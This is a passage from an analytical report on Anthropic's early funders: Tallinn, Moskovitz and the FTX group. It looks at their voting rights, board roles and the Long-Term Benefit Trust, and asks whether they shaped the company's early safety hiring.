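Two documents from before the deal support him: Amodei's 2017 email objecting to a source of money for OpenAI, and his memo on public-good and market companies. Someone who wanted a company to be three-quarters public good would naturally avoid investors who expected it to be three-quarters market.

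Anthropic's announcement also suggested that investors should not expect quick profits. Amodei said that the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term". It planned to make large models more reliable, build tools for interpreting them, and find better ways to use human feedback in their development. The founders had already worked on interpretability and human feedback at OpenAI, so nothing in the plan seems to have needed to come from an investor. Anthropic also said that the research would need a great deal of computing power. The investors were therefore paying for large models as well as safety research, and the announcement does not give a breakdown between the two.

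A less flattering possible explanation for the founders' preference is that, after their disputes with Sam Altman, they wanted investors who would leave them alone. A wealthy individual who approves of a company's mission may interfere less than a venture fund. If this explanation is right, the founders chose these investors partly to avoid any pressure, including pressure over hiring.

The reluctance to take commercial money did not last long, and by April 2023 Google had invested $300 million. Tallinn's remark covers only the initial strategy, which is the part relevant to the first safety hires.

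The founders would not have had to search hard for a suitable lead investor. Kahn's profile of Tallinn appeared in Fortune weeks before the seven announced that they were leaving. The founders would already have known his views, but the profile shows that he had stated them publicly before the deal and didn't adopt them to suit the company.

### Wei Dai's refusal

At least one person who feared AI turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He was Wei Dai, a computer engineer who designed an early proposal for digital money and has written about the dangers of AI for many years. The date of the offer is unclear, but somebody later asked him whether he regretted missing a gain of about 350 times the investment, which would fit the 2021 round much better than the 2022 round.

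Dai's main reason was that he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or its views on safety. He also did not want to be personally involved in something he thought increased the risk of human extinction. And he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said in the company's favour.

He had no regrets. A large profit would have been useful only if he could give it to people who would do good with it, and he found such people hard to identify. He had often regretted his earlier attempts to direct money to others. He wrote that well-meaning people frequently make things worse, and gave Anthropic as an example. To invest in the company just to donate the proceeds, he would have needed to be confident that the overall effect was clearly positive. Tallinn had accepted a lower standard, asking only whether refusing would have been obviously better.

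People often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if he is so afraid of it, and he cited Dai's refusal when he discussed this criticism. His usual answer is that somebody else would have bought the shares. But if every worried investor reasons this way, none of them refuses, and the company gets the approval of the people who might have warned others against it. Tallinn agreed that the criticism was fair when applied to the policy that all such investors should follow, rather than to one investor's decision. He drew on functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Dai replied that he had relied mostly on ordinary moral judgement and had not used that theory, which he did not think anyone yet knew how to apply to human beings.

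Dai's case shows that fear of AI was not enough to make someone invest. An investor also had to believe that Anthropic's plans would do more good than harm, or at least no more harm than would happen anyway. The people who invested therefore already agreed with the founders about more than the danger, and they were unlikely to disagree with them much over whether to hire safety researchers.

His worry about bias also applies to the evidence. If owning shares in a company makes people think better of it, some of the agreement between Anthropic and its investors may have developed after they invested. Their later statements would then exaggerate how closely they agreed in 2021.

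### How far to trust the recollections

Most of the people who have described the deal did very well financially from it. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) gives a reported value of about $18 billion for Tallinn's stake. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake would also be worth billions, but they moved it into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling the shares. The transfer makes it easier to believe that money was not their main concern, but it doesn't settle what they intended in 2021, because they had already owned the shares for more than three years.

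Tallinn has a reason to say that Anthropic would have found the money anyway, because it answers the charge that he helped speed up AI. His less convenient statements deserve more trust. He told a journalist that his strategy had failed, publicly accepted that his critics had a point, and did not take credit for Anthropic's early recruits when he could have. Dai has no shares, but he does have an expensive decision to defend.

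There is fairly good evidence that the funders chose the founders. Tallinn had followed Amodei's career for years before leading the round, and Dai's refusal shows that people in this circle were judging the company on its merits. The evidence that the founders chose the funders is weaker, consisting mainly of Tallinn's opinion of their motives, the second-hand account from Forbes, and documents Amodei wrote about other funders and companies.

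The founders may not have screened investors for their views on safety, even though three of the five named backers were worried about AI. Having that many would be a remarkable coincidence if the founders had sold shares to the first people who offered. But personal connections could also explain it, since most founders raise their first money from people they know, and the Amodeis knew Tallinn and Karnofsky.

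## What powers did Tallinn and Moskovitz get, and how did they use them?

Besides votes, board seats and conditions on the money, an investor can influence a company by attending board meetings as an observer, refusing to invest again, advising the founders in private or criticising them in public. Tallinn and Moskovitz each used some of these powers at Anthropic. There is much more evidence about the formal and public ones than about private advice, though private advice is probably how most investors influence hiring.

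### Votes and the size of the stake

Reports have put Anthropic's valuation at the time of the Series A at $550 million. The figure is unofficial, since Anthropic gave no valuation when it announced the round, and it is unclear whether it includes the $124 million that investors put in. If it does, they bought about 22.5% of the company (124/550). If it does not, the company was worth $674 million after the investment, and they bought about 18.4% (124/674).

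These percentages are for all the Series A investors together. Tallinn's share depends on how much of the round he paid for, so the table shows the share he would have bought with different amounts.

| Amount invested | Share if the $550 million includes the new money | Share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| $124 million (the whole round) | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| $62 million (half) | 11.3% | 9.2% |
| $31 million (a quarter) | 5.6% | 4.6% |

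Even together, the investors held only a minority stake. They would have owned half of Anthropic only if it had been worth $248 million including their money, less than half the reported valuation. They also had no obvious reason to vote as a group. Eric Schmidt, for example, did not share Tallinn's history of funding work on AI risk.

An investor's share of the votes can differ from their share of the company's value. Startups usually reserve some shares for future employees, and nobody can vote with those until the company issues them. If Anthropic had reserved a tenth of its shares, a 22.5% stake would have carried about 25% of the votes. Series A investors also often get a veto over a few large decisions, such as selling the company, but not normally over hiring researchers.

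The Series A shares probably carried votes. When Tallinn corrected a critic in 2025, he said that FTX had bought non-voting shares in the later Series B round, which suggests that his own first shares were different. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that the Series B shares had no voting rights. Tallinn also invested in that round, which increased his financial stake in Anthropic but gave him no more say over its directors.

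Tallinn's percentage stake has since shrunk because Anthropic kept selling new shares to other people. The company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and later fell towards $1 trillion, according to Nolan. His reported $18 billion stake would be about 1% of the company at the higher value and 1.8% at the lower one.

### Luke Muehlhauser's seat on the board

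Tallinn chose not to take a seat on the board, though it would have given him more influence than his shares did. According to Semafor, he wanted someone he trusted to join instead, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser had once run MIRI, and by 2023 he worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn said he had been looking for "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about".

Lead investors often negotiate a right to name a director, but if Tallinn had to argue for Muehlhauser, he probably didn't have that right. The founders therefore seem to have accepted a candidate they could have refused. They had little reason to refuse him, since Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, helped run the organisation where Muehlhauser worked. Muehlhauser's appointment is the clearest case of an early investor asking for a particular person and getting him, but the founders probably liked the choice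 too.

Muehlhauser also had a connection with Moskovitz, whose money paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, so one director was close to both of the best-known early funders. But a director has a legal duty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, and can't just carry out the wishes of the investor who recommended him.

Neither Semafor nor Anthropic gives the date when Muehlhauser joined Anthropic's board. He left in late May 2024, when Anthropic announced that he had decided to step down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said that being a director conflicted with that work, particularly Open Philanthropy's efforts to influence AI policy. Some commentators found this hard to understand. One argued that the Anthropic seat was the more important of his two jobs, and that Open Philanthropy could have found someone with similar views to do the other.

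The shareholders were probably about to lose control of Muehlhauser's seat anyway. Anthropic had agreed to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect a second director from July 2024, and people who compared press reports with the company's incorporation documents concluded that the trust would take over his seat. If they were right, his resignation brought the change forward by about two months. He still gave up the chance that the trustees would choose him again.

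There is very little information about what he did as a director. In the announcement of his departure, Daniela Amodei thanked him for his "guidance and thoughtfulness" and said he had helped the company grow in line with its public benefit mission. Companies normally say such things about departing directors, and she didn't mention staffing or any particular decision.

Just before Muehlhauser left the board, the other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, a venture capital firm. A proposal needed three of the four votes to pass, so the two founders could block anything they both opposed. Muehlhauser could ask why the interpretability team was not larger and make it uncomfortable for the founders to answer badly, but he could not hire anyone himself.

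His departure also left the board without the one director known to have had Tallinn's support, while Spark Capital still had a seat. On the same day, Anthropic announced a new director, Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. The announcement emphasised his experience of building large technology companies. If Tallinn had hoped to keep a specialist in AI risk on the board permanently, he did not succeed.

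### Moskovitz as a board observer

Moskovitz was a board observer, a weaker position than Muehlhauser's. The New York Times article that Jacobine reproduced does not give the dates when Moskovitz started or stopped. It is unclear whether Tallinn was ever an observer. Semafor describes his dealings with the board but does not mention him attending its meetings.

An observer can still influence a board's decisions. Boards usually discuss the annual budget and planned headcount, and an observer normally sees the same papers as the directors. If Anthropic was planning to hire far more engineers for its products than researchers for its safety teams, Moskovitz could have noticed and objected before the plan was final, though he would have had to persuade someone with a vote to change it.

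We don't know whether Moskovitz ever did this, because observers do not usually publish what they say at board meetings. His position gave him chances to offer advice, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what he advised.

### Conditions on the money, and the threat of withholding more

An investor can also write requirements into the contract. Moskovitz knew that an AI company might accept such terms, because Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI had given Karnofsky a board seat. In their accounts of the Series A, none of the participants mentions a condition about safety staff.

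Such a condition may have seemed unnecessary, because Anthropic's announced research plan already covered most of what a safety-minded investor would ask for. It would also have been hard to enforce unless it specified teams or numbers, because a company that considers almost all of its work to be safety research could meet a vague target without hiring anyone it had not already planned to hire.

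Refusing to invest again is often a more practical threat, since young companies usually need more money within a year or two. When Anthropic announced its Series B in April 2022, it listed Tallinn among the investors but not Moskovitz. He may have declined because he was unhappy with the company, or equally because he thought it no longer needed him, since Bankman-Fried's group left only about $80 million of the round for everyone else.

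Whatever Moskovitz's reason, the threat soon became much weaker. Anthropic raised $7 billion in the year to May 2024, mostly from Amazon and Google, according to TIME. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total it had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion. The whole Series A was less than a thousandth of that.

The early investors had the most bargaining power in the first months of 2021, before the company had any other large sum in the bank. Even then they may not have had much. Tallinn thought the founders could have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. If he is right about the valuation, the founders gave up more of the company than necessary to have investors like him, so they must have wanted something from him besides money. That would have given him some influence. But if they wanted an investor who would leave them alone, using that influence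 would have removed their reason for choosing him.

### What Moskovitz thought Amodei had promised

The closest thing to a known condition concerns the speed of AI development. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the model Anthropic released in June 2024, Amodei gave Moskovitz the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Under such a commitment, Anthropic might build very capable models for its own research, but it would not release one clearly better than what competitors offered, since that could push competitors to move faster.

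Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had the same impression after a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic planned to train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones to the public. This fits how the company behaved at the time. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until the following year, and Tallinn told Semafor that the company waited because of safety concerns.

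In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its competitors' best models. Several people then asked what had become of the commitment. Some employees replied that it had never been an explicit policy, though it might have described the company's priorities a couple of years earlier. One remembered a vaguer strategy of thinking carefully about when to release models. Amodei may have changed his mind, or an investor may have taken his intentions at the time as a promise. Critics suspect he was deliberately unclear because Moskovitz's support was useful to him.

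According to the forum post, which is itself critical of Anthropic, this was never a hard public commitment. Moskovitz evidently had no contract to enforce it with, either. The episode suggests that early investors discussed their worries with Amodei and that he reassured them, probably intentionally. It also shows that such reassurance gave them little protection once the company had a commercial reason to act differently.

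An investor might have left a conversation with a similar understanding about safety hiring, but nobody has complained that Anthropic broke one. Perhaps no such understanding existed, or perhaps the founders kept to it easily because they already planned to hire safety staff.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 Tallinn's Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk and many researchers signed it, but Anthropic did not. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company did not sign petitions as a matter of policy. The company added that debate about how to make AI safer was helpful.

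Tallinn had led Anthropic's first financing and helped choose one of its directors, but he could not get the company to sign a letter from his own institute. He told Semafor that "Plan A failed", meaning his strategy of steering AI companies by investing in them. He complained that people in the companies were worried in private but avoided any public step to address the problem.

In the same interview, Tallinn called Anthropic "way more safety conscious" than any other laboratory he had seen, and praised its "constitutional AI" method, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles. But he objected that even a careful company was working on something too dangerous, and that competition had made the whole field move too fast for any one company to control. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a new model. Hiring more safety researchers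 would not have satisfied him, and he did not ask for that in the interview.

Tallinn's public criticism also had little chance of changing Anthropic's policy. He could embarrass the founders, whose reputation among people worried about AI mattered for recruiting, but he could no longer threaten the company's finances because Google had recently invested more than twice the size of the Series A.

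### Moskovitz's stake and his 2026 statement

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna, declined to tell The New York Times which nonprofit has held their Anthropic shares since early 2025. If the shares carry votes, someone at the nonprofit presumably decides how to cast them, and outsiders can't tell how much say Moskovitz has.

The transfer removed his financial reason to stay quiet about the company, though he could also have spoken earlier. On the day of the listing, he said in a statement that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He had already expressed similar worries in several social media posts. It was an unusually public disagreement between a company and one of its early funders.

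The two sides may be closer than this suggests. Moskovitz asked every leading company to slow down, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept limits on the pace of development if the whole industry adopted them. Anthropic will not slow down by itself. Contrary to Moskovitz's advice, the prospectus describes a plan to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and warns that Anthropic could lose to its competitors if this fails.

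### Who controls Anthropic now

Since the listing, the founders have been able to outvote Tallinn, Moskovitz and all other shareholders combined on general shareholder matters. According to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on these matters and no claim on Anthropic's value.

The exception is the election of directors chosen by the LTBT, which uses another special class of shares called Class T. So the founders control most shareholder votes, while the trustees control most board seats. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who could say no if safety and profit conflicted. Under the written rules, the trust's directors could, because a majority of the board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can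 overrule the trust, and that the trust would run Anthropic only after enough of the founders had left.

The early investors do not seem to have designed this system. TIME attributes it to the founders, who decided in 2021 to make Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Israel called this "a flexibility, not a mandate". The directors may put safety first, but the public can't sue them if they don't. The founders added the trust in 2023, so it can't explain the first safety hires.

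Anthropic's executives also picked the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, who had written the 2016 research agenda with Amodei and Olah, and Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. People from the movement therefore had a formal role in overseeing Anthropic, but the company's leaders gave it to them, not its investors. Christiano had resigned by April 2024, before taking a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Robinson's term ended in January 2026, when the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust (Anthropic, 2026). Existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company.

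The trust was slow to use its powers. Under the incorporation documents that TIME saw, it would be able to elect three of five directors by November 2024. Anthropic did not announce that directors chosen by the trust made up a majority until April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, thought this majority probably included Daniela Amodei. Kreps resigned the following month, leaving the trust with three of six directors by Kingston's count. It had four of seven by the time of the listing.

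People who worry about AI have doubted for years that the trust would stand up to the company. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, pointed out that such an agreement could easily, even unintentionally, leave the trustees without real power. Kingston was more concerned about the trustees themselves, who he thought knew a good deal about foreign policy and economics but less about the danger of losing control of an AI system. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the latest appointment in October and expected the listing to put more pressure on the structure.

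Before the listing, the Series A investors may have had more power over the trust than the size of their investment suggests. A large enough majority of voting shareholders could rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement. Israel said in 2024 that Amazon, Google and the Series B investors held no voting shares, which left fewer shareholders with a vote. If the Series A shares carried votes, Tallinn and Moskovitz could have helped to protect the trust or to weaken it. However, this was power over the company's governance, and it could have affected the hiring of safety researchers only very indirectly.

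### Could they have influenced hiring anyway?

Tallinn could not get Anthropic to sign the pause letter, Moskovitz could not hold the company to what he thought it had promised, and neither has persuaded it to slow down. Their failure on the subject they cared about most suggests, but does not prove, that they could not have dictated whom the company hired.

This argument has some force, but the two requests are very different. An AI company that slows down could lose its customers and its place among the leaders. Ten more safety researchers would have cost Anthropic perhaps a few million dollars a year in 2021, when it had $124 million to spend, and they might have improved its models as well. Founders who refuse to slow down may still agree to hire more safety researchers, especially if an investor they like asks.

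The dates also weaken the argument. All the known disagreements come from 2023 or later, when Anthropic had much larger investors or could easily find them. The founders may have listened to Tallinn more carefully in the spring of 2021, when he was leading their only announced financing, so his failure to change their minds about a letter two years later is fairly weak evidence about that period.

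The founders and the early investors agreed about hiring, and the company was recruiting mostly from the AI safety community anyway. If Tallinn told Amodei in 2021 that he should hire more people to work on interpretability, Amodei would probably have said that he was already doing so. Nobody would have had to vote, threaten or complain, so there would be no dispute for journalists to find. The lack of known arguments about safety staff is therefore weak evidence that the investors had no influence.

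The absence of a trace isn't evidence that the investors did have influence, either. If their influence would have left no trace, finding none doesn't show that it existed. And the more the investors and founders agreed, the less there was for the investors to change, because asking founders for something they have already planned doesn't put pressure on them.

Tallinn or Moskovitz might still have influenced hiring at the margin by persuading the founders to hire, say, eight safety researchers instead of five, to hire them six months sooner, or to choose people who worried more about catastrophe than about everyday faults in AI systems. Muehlhauser knew many such people from his years at MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and could have recommended some without a formal board decision. A hiring plan from before the founders' first talks with Tallinn would help show whether any of this happened,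 especially if it could be compared with Anthropic's actual hires.

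## What did the FTX stake change, before and after FTX collapsed?

Bankman-Fried's group invested about $500 million in Anthropic, roughly four times as much as all the Series A investors combined, but got less formal power than Tallinn or Moskovitz. FTX went bankrupt about seven months after Anthropic announced the deal. If the group had been pressing Anthropic to hire safety staff, that pressure would have ended with the bankruptcy, and safety hiring should have slowed afterwards.

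### The Series B and the size of the stake

Bankman-Fried led the $580 million Series B, which Anthropic announced in April 2022. The other investors it named were Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, James McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. About 86% of the money came from the FTX and Alameda group.

The announcement lists Bankman-Fried, Ellison and Singh as individuals, but a company held the group's shares. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, identifies it as Clifton Bay, an FTX subsidiary. The company was formerly called Alameda Research Ventures, according to the *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (Clifton Bay Investments, 2024) that it later signed to sell its shares. John Ray, the restructuring specialist who took over FTX when it failed, told the bankruptcy court in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022) that Bankman-Fried directly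 owned about 67% of Clifton Bay. "Subsidiary" is therefore a loose description, and Bankman-Fried controlled the Anthropic stake himself, without needing the agreement of FTX's outside shareholders. It is unclear whether Ellison and Singh also invested their own money.

Clifton Bay had almost no money of its own either. Its September 2022 balance sheet showed $1.52 billion in assets and nearly as much debt, including $1.4 billion owed to Alameda Research Ltd. Ray warned the court that he had no confidence in these figures, because Bankman-Fried's companies had produced them without an audit. If they are roughly right, the group probably paid for its Anthropic shares with money borrowed from Alameda. In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, whose deposits Alameda had been spending.

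FTX probably bought 13.56% of Anthropic originally, the figure given in Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), though other news reports put the stake at 8%. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) reports that Anthropic was valued at $3.4 billion at the time. An investment of $500 million would have bought 14.7% of the company if that valuation included the new money, and 12.8% if it didn't. By early 2024 the stake had shrunk to 7.84%, according to court documents cited in Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds to acquire FTX's $1 bln*, after Anthropic sold many new shares to other investors. Unchained reports that Bankman-Fried paid $500 million for 8%, but that would have valued Anthropic at $6.25 billion, nearly twice the value Axios gives.

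The date of the investment is also uncertain. Reuters and Unchained both put it in 2021, months before the announcement. They may be wrong, since Tallinn recalled in 2025 that FTX bought its shares after the company was "well on its way". But the group may have agreed to invest, or paid some of the money, in late 2021. In that case, the money could have funded part of the research that Anthropic described in April 2022 as already done.

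### Why the shares carried no votes

Amodei told Big Technology in an interview that Bankman-Fried was a good fit because he believed in AI's rapid progress and was interested in safety. But Amodei said he had also seen enough red flags to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. He added that Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out to be far worse than he had imagined.

He said this in 2025, when anyone who had taken Bankman-Fried's money had an incentive to say they had been suspicious of him. He didn't say what the red flags were.

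His explanation also seems incomplete, since nobody else in the Series B got votes either, including Tallinn, about whom there were no known concerns. Google and Amazon didn't get votes when they invested later. The founders may have wanted to keep votes away from every large new investor, in which case their doubts about Bankman-Fried would explain only why he didn't get a board seat. Or they may have designed the terms with him in mind and then offered the same shares to everyone else in the round. Either way, they raised more than half a billion dollars without giving the new investors a say in choosing directors.

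When FTX failed, outsiders didn't know that its Anthropic shares carried no votes. One commenter in an online thread among effective altruists, *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, thought this might be the case but couldn't check, because Anthropic's governing documents were not public. If the shares had carried votes, Bankman-Fried could have had real influence on the board, and so could whoever bought the shares from the bankruptcy court.

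Bankman-Fried had the most leverage before he invested, because he was providing most of the round and Anthropic would have struggled to replace him at short notice. He could have asked for a larger alignment team as a condition of investing, and the founders could have agreed without giving up much. Amodei mentions no such request in his account of the deal. He told Big Technology that his usual pitch to investors was that Anthropic had the talent to build leading models at a tenth of the cost. That pitch would also have appealed to an ordinary technology fund, though he may have said more about safety to investors who worried about AI.

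After investing, Bankman-Fried could only offer Anthropic advice or hint that he might not invest again. The hint could have mattered in the summer of 2022, when he still seemed able to finance another round. However, there is some reason to doubt that he watched Anthropic closely. Ray found that many of the FTX companies had never held a board meeting and couldn't produce a complete list of their employees. Since Bankman-Fried paid so little attention to how his own companies were run, he probably didn't spend much time on Anthropic's hiring plan.

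Bankman-Fried invested by far the most money but accepted the weakest rights, which counts against the idea that the early funders bought control over Anthropic's safety policy. He could still have influenced the founders by persuasion.

### What the money was for

Anthropic announced its Series B about a year after its Series A. By then it had around 40 employees and had already published safety research. Daniela Amodei said in the announcement that "we've built out the organization" and that the company was now focusing on its culture and governance. Her description was probably a little optimistic for a company of that size, but she clearly did not see the new money as a way to start a safety team.

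Anthropic said it would spend the money on infrastructure for experiments on large models. The only teams it named as adding staff were policy and societal impacts, which it was already building. It also planned to expand overall in 2022, but did not say how many of the new employees would work on safety.

Anthropic's main expense must have been infrastructure rather than salaries, as a rough calculation shows. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, including benefits and office space, forty employees would have cost $20 million a year. The $124 million from the Series A could have paid them for about six years, or three years at twice the cost per person. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its safety staff without Bankman-Fried's money, as long as it didn't also want to train very large models.

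Anthropic did want to train large models, and it had a safety argument for doing so. Its researchers had found that large language models can suddenly get better at a task as they grow, which makes it risky to assume that a small model will have the same faults as a large one. The announcement cited this finding as a reason to study safety problems at scale. Safety researchers who accept the argument need access to large models, and the FTX money helped to provide them. This effect has more to do with the kind of safety research Anthropic could do than with the number of people it could afford to employ.

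The same computers could also make Anthropic's models more capable. Dario Amodei said the company would use the money to explore the "predictable scaling properties" of AI systems while watching for unexpected abilities and safety problems. He had studied both subjects at OpenAI. Anthropic could hardly have divided the budget between them, because both required training large models.

### The collapse as a test of pressure

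FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and Ray replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive that day. The new management appointed Rishi Jain, who had spent his career in corporate restructuring, as an independent director for the group of companies that included Clifton Bay. Jain and Ray had to recover as much money as possible for FTX's creditors, and they had no obvious reason to care how many interpretability researchers Anthropic employed.

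If Bankman-Fried had been keeping Anthropic's safety hiring above the level the founders wanted, the founders could have let it fall after FTX collapsed. They might have left vacancies unfilled or moved researchers to commercial products. The change would have taken some months to show, since people who had accepted jobs in October would still have started in January.

Anthropic's published work shows no sign of such a change. It published its constitutional AI method in December 2022, but the researchers must have done nearly all the work before FTX failed, so later evidence is better. In a September interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei still presented constitutional AI as central to how the company trained its models. That same month Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. In October, almost a year after FTX failed,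 it published a major interpretability result.

Staff numbers are less informative. Anthropic grew after the collapse, but according to Big Technology it tried to stay below 150 employees until it launched its Claude chatbot in July 2023. Co-founder Jack Clark said it started to grow a lot then. Eric Schmidt, who invested in 2021, recalled that Amodei had promised him "brilliant scientists" and a very small company, and thought Amodei had kept only the first promise. The limit suggests that the founders did try to keep the company small for about two years, and that they changed their minds because of Claude's success, not the loss of FTX.

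Neither figure shows how many of the new employees worked on safety. If, for example, 20 of Anthropic's 40 employees did so in April 2022, and 40 of 150 a little over a year later, the number of safety staff would have doubled while their share of the company fell from 50% to 27%. People could then cite the falling share as evidence that Bankman-Fried had pressed for safety hiring, or the rising number as evidence against it. Settling this would require each person's hiring date and job, and preferably also a list of the jobs Anthropic had planned to fill before November 2022.

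Anthropic kept FTX's money after the collapse, so comparing staffing before and after would be a poor test of whether the money enabled safety hiring, even with complete staff records. FTX's new managers treated the Anthropic shares as property they could sell, which suggests that the FTX group had paid for them in full.

Comparing safety hiring before and after FTX's collapse is better suited to detecting investor pressure, but only from Bankman-Fried's group. Tallinn was still a shareholder, and he worried about AI at least as much as Bankman-Fried did. If the founders had been hiring safety researchers partly to please such investors, they still had reason to continue. Steady hiring after November 2022 would therefore not rule out influence from other early funders.

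Other events make the following year still harder to interpret. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy filing. Its success gave Anthropic a strong reason to hire people who could build and sell products, and made AI companies much more attractive to investors. By September 2023, Salesforce and Amazon had joined Google as investors in Anthropic. Competition with ChatGPT would explain a drop in safety hiring in 2023 at least as well as the loss of Bankman-Fried would, and the new investment could explain an increase.

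FTX's failure may even have made safety researchers easier to hire. Mathews and Goldman note that Bankman-Fried had also supported other efforts to reduce the danger from AI. When his money disappeared, some of the people who depended on it presumably had to look for work, and Anthropic was one of the few companies that wanted their skills. The collapse could therefore have increased Anthropic's safety hiring while removing an investor who had been asking for it, which might have made either effect hard to see.

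Still, what happened after the collapse is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the pressure explanation, in which the founders had little interest in safety and Bankman-Fried made them spend money on it. Such founders would have had an excellent excuse to cut back in 2023, when their main supporter was in disgrace and their largest competitor had the industry's most popular new product. Anthropic's founders instead kept publishing safety research and wrote a policy that restricted their own company. This fits selection and an enabling effect equally well. It is also compatible with modest pressure in 2022, for example if Bankman-Fried had persuaded Amodei to hire a few more people than he had intended.

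### The sale of the stake

In February 2024, the bankruptcy court allowed FTX's managers to sell the shares, which they did in two parts. In March they agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of the stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. An investment company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government fund, bought $500 million worth, and the trading firm Jane Street bought about $100 million worth. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* adds that funds managed by Fidelity bought more than $44 million worth. The cryptocurrency site Bitcoinist reports that the remaining 15 million shares later sold for $452 million, with the venture capital firm G Squared as the largest buyer. The two sales raised about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what Bankman-Fried's group had paid,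 and the managers used the money to help repay FTX's customers. A commenter in the 2022 thread had predicted that it would be very hard to recover even the original price. The buyers had to accept the same restrictions as Clifton Bay, so they got no votes either. Even so, Reuters, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic had privately ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer.

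## Who worked on safety at Anthropic, and when were they hired?

Five days after Anthropic announced its Series A, *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (Moss, 2 June 2021) reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees had joined Dario and Daniela Amodei at the company. Five of the nine were presumably the other co-founders, so at least four more colleagues had joined the founders. Anthropic therefore had at least eleven people, and probably more, since Moss counted only those who came from OpenAI.

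There is no public list of Anthropic's early employees with their jobs and starting dates. The best substitute is a pair of research papers from December 2021 that describe each contributor's work in some detail. Together they name 29 people who seem to have worked at Anthropic. Between 8 and 25 of them worked on safety, depending mostly on how one counts the engineers who built and trained the models.

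### The first recruits from OpenAI

Sources differ slightly on who the founders were. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus mentions the two Amodeis and "five other co-founders", while Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors, also counts Benjamin Mann. Mann, who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, was an early employee, so whether he is called a founder doesn't affect the number of staff.

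Author lists help identify the other recruits. The 2020 GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, eight of whom were publishing under Anthropic's name by the end of 2021. Five were founders (Dario Amodei, Brown, Clark, Kaplan and McCandlish), and the others were Mann, Amanda Askell and Tom Henighan. Danny Hernandez and Nicholas Joseph had also come from OpenAI. Any four of these five non-founders could be the four people Moss counted, although some may have arrived after June.

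The recruits from OpenAI were not all safety researchers. According to the contribution lists in the December papers, Askell worked on how an AI assistant should behave, while Henighan managed the company's computing cluster and Joseph helped build its system for training large models. The founders had also divided their work between safety and other areas. Olah led the interpretability research, Kaplan led the alignment project, and Brown and McCandlish led the work on training models. Clark worked on policy, and the Amodeis ran the company.

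### What the December 2021 papers did

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues looked for simple ways to make a language model behave well. They called a model aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless", and wrote tests for these qualities.

Their simplest method was to show the model 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant before each real one. This improved the model's behaviour, and larger models improved more. Reading the conversations first made small models worse at other tasks, but not large ones. The researchers then compared two ways of training a model on human judgements, teaching it either to imitate good answers or to rank better answers above worse ones. Ranking worked much better where answers varied by degree, as with the quality of a summary. It made little difference where an answer was simply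 right or wrong, as with code that must pass tests.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked on interpretability. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), they studied very small versions of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Their models had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and lacked some of the usual parts. In the two-layer models they found "induction heads", components that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. The researchers hoped such methods would eventually help people explain, and perhaps foresee, dangerous behaviour in large models.

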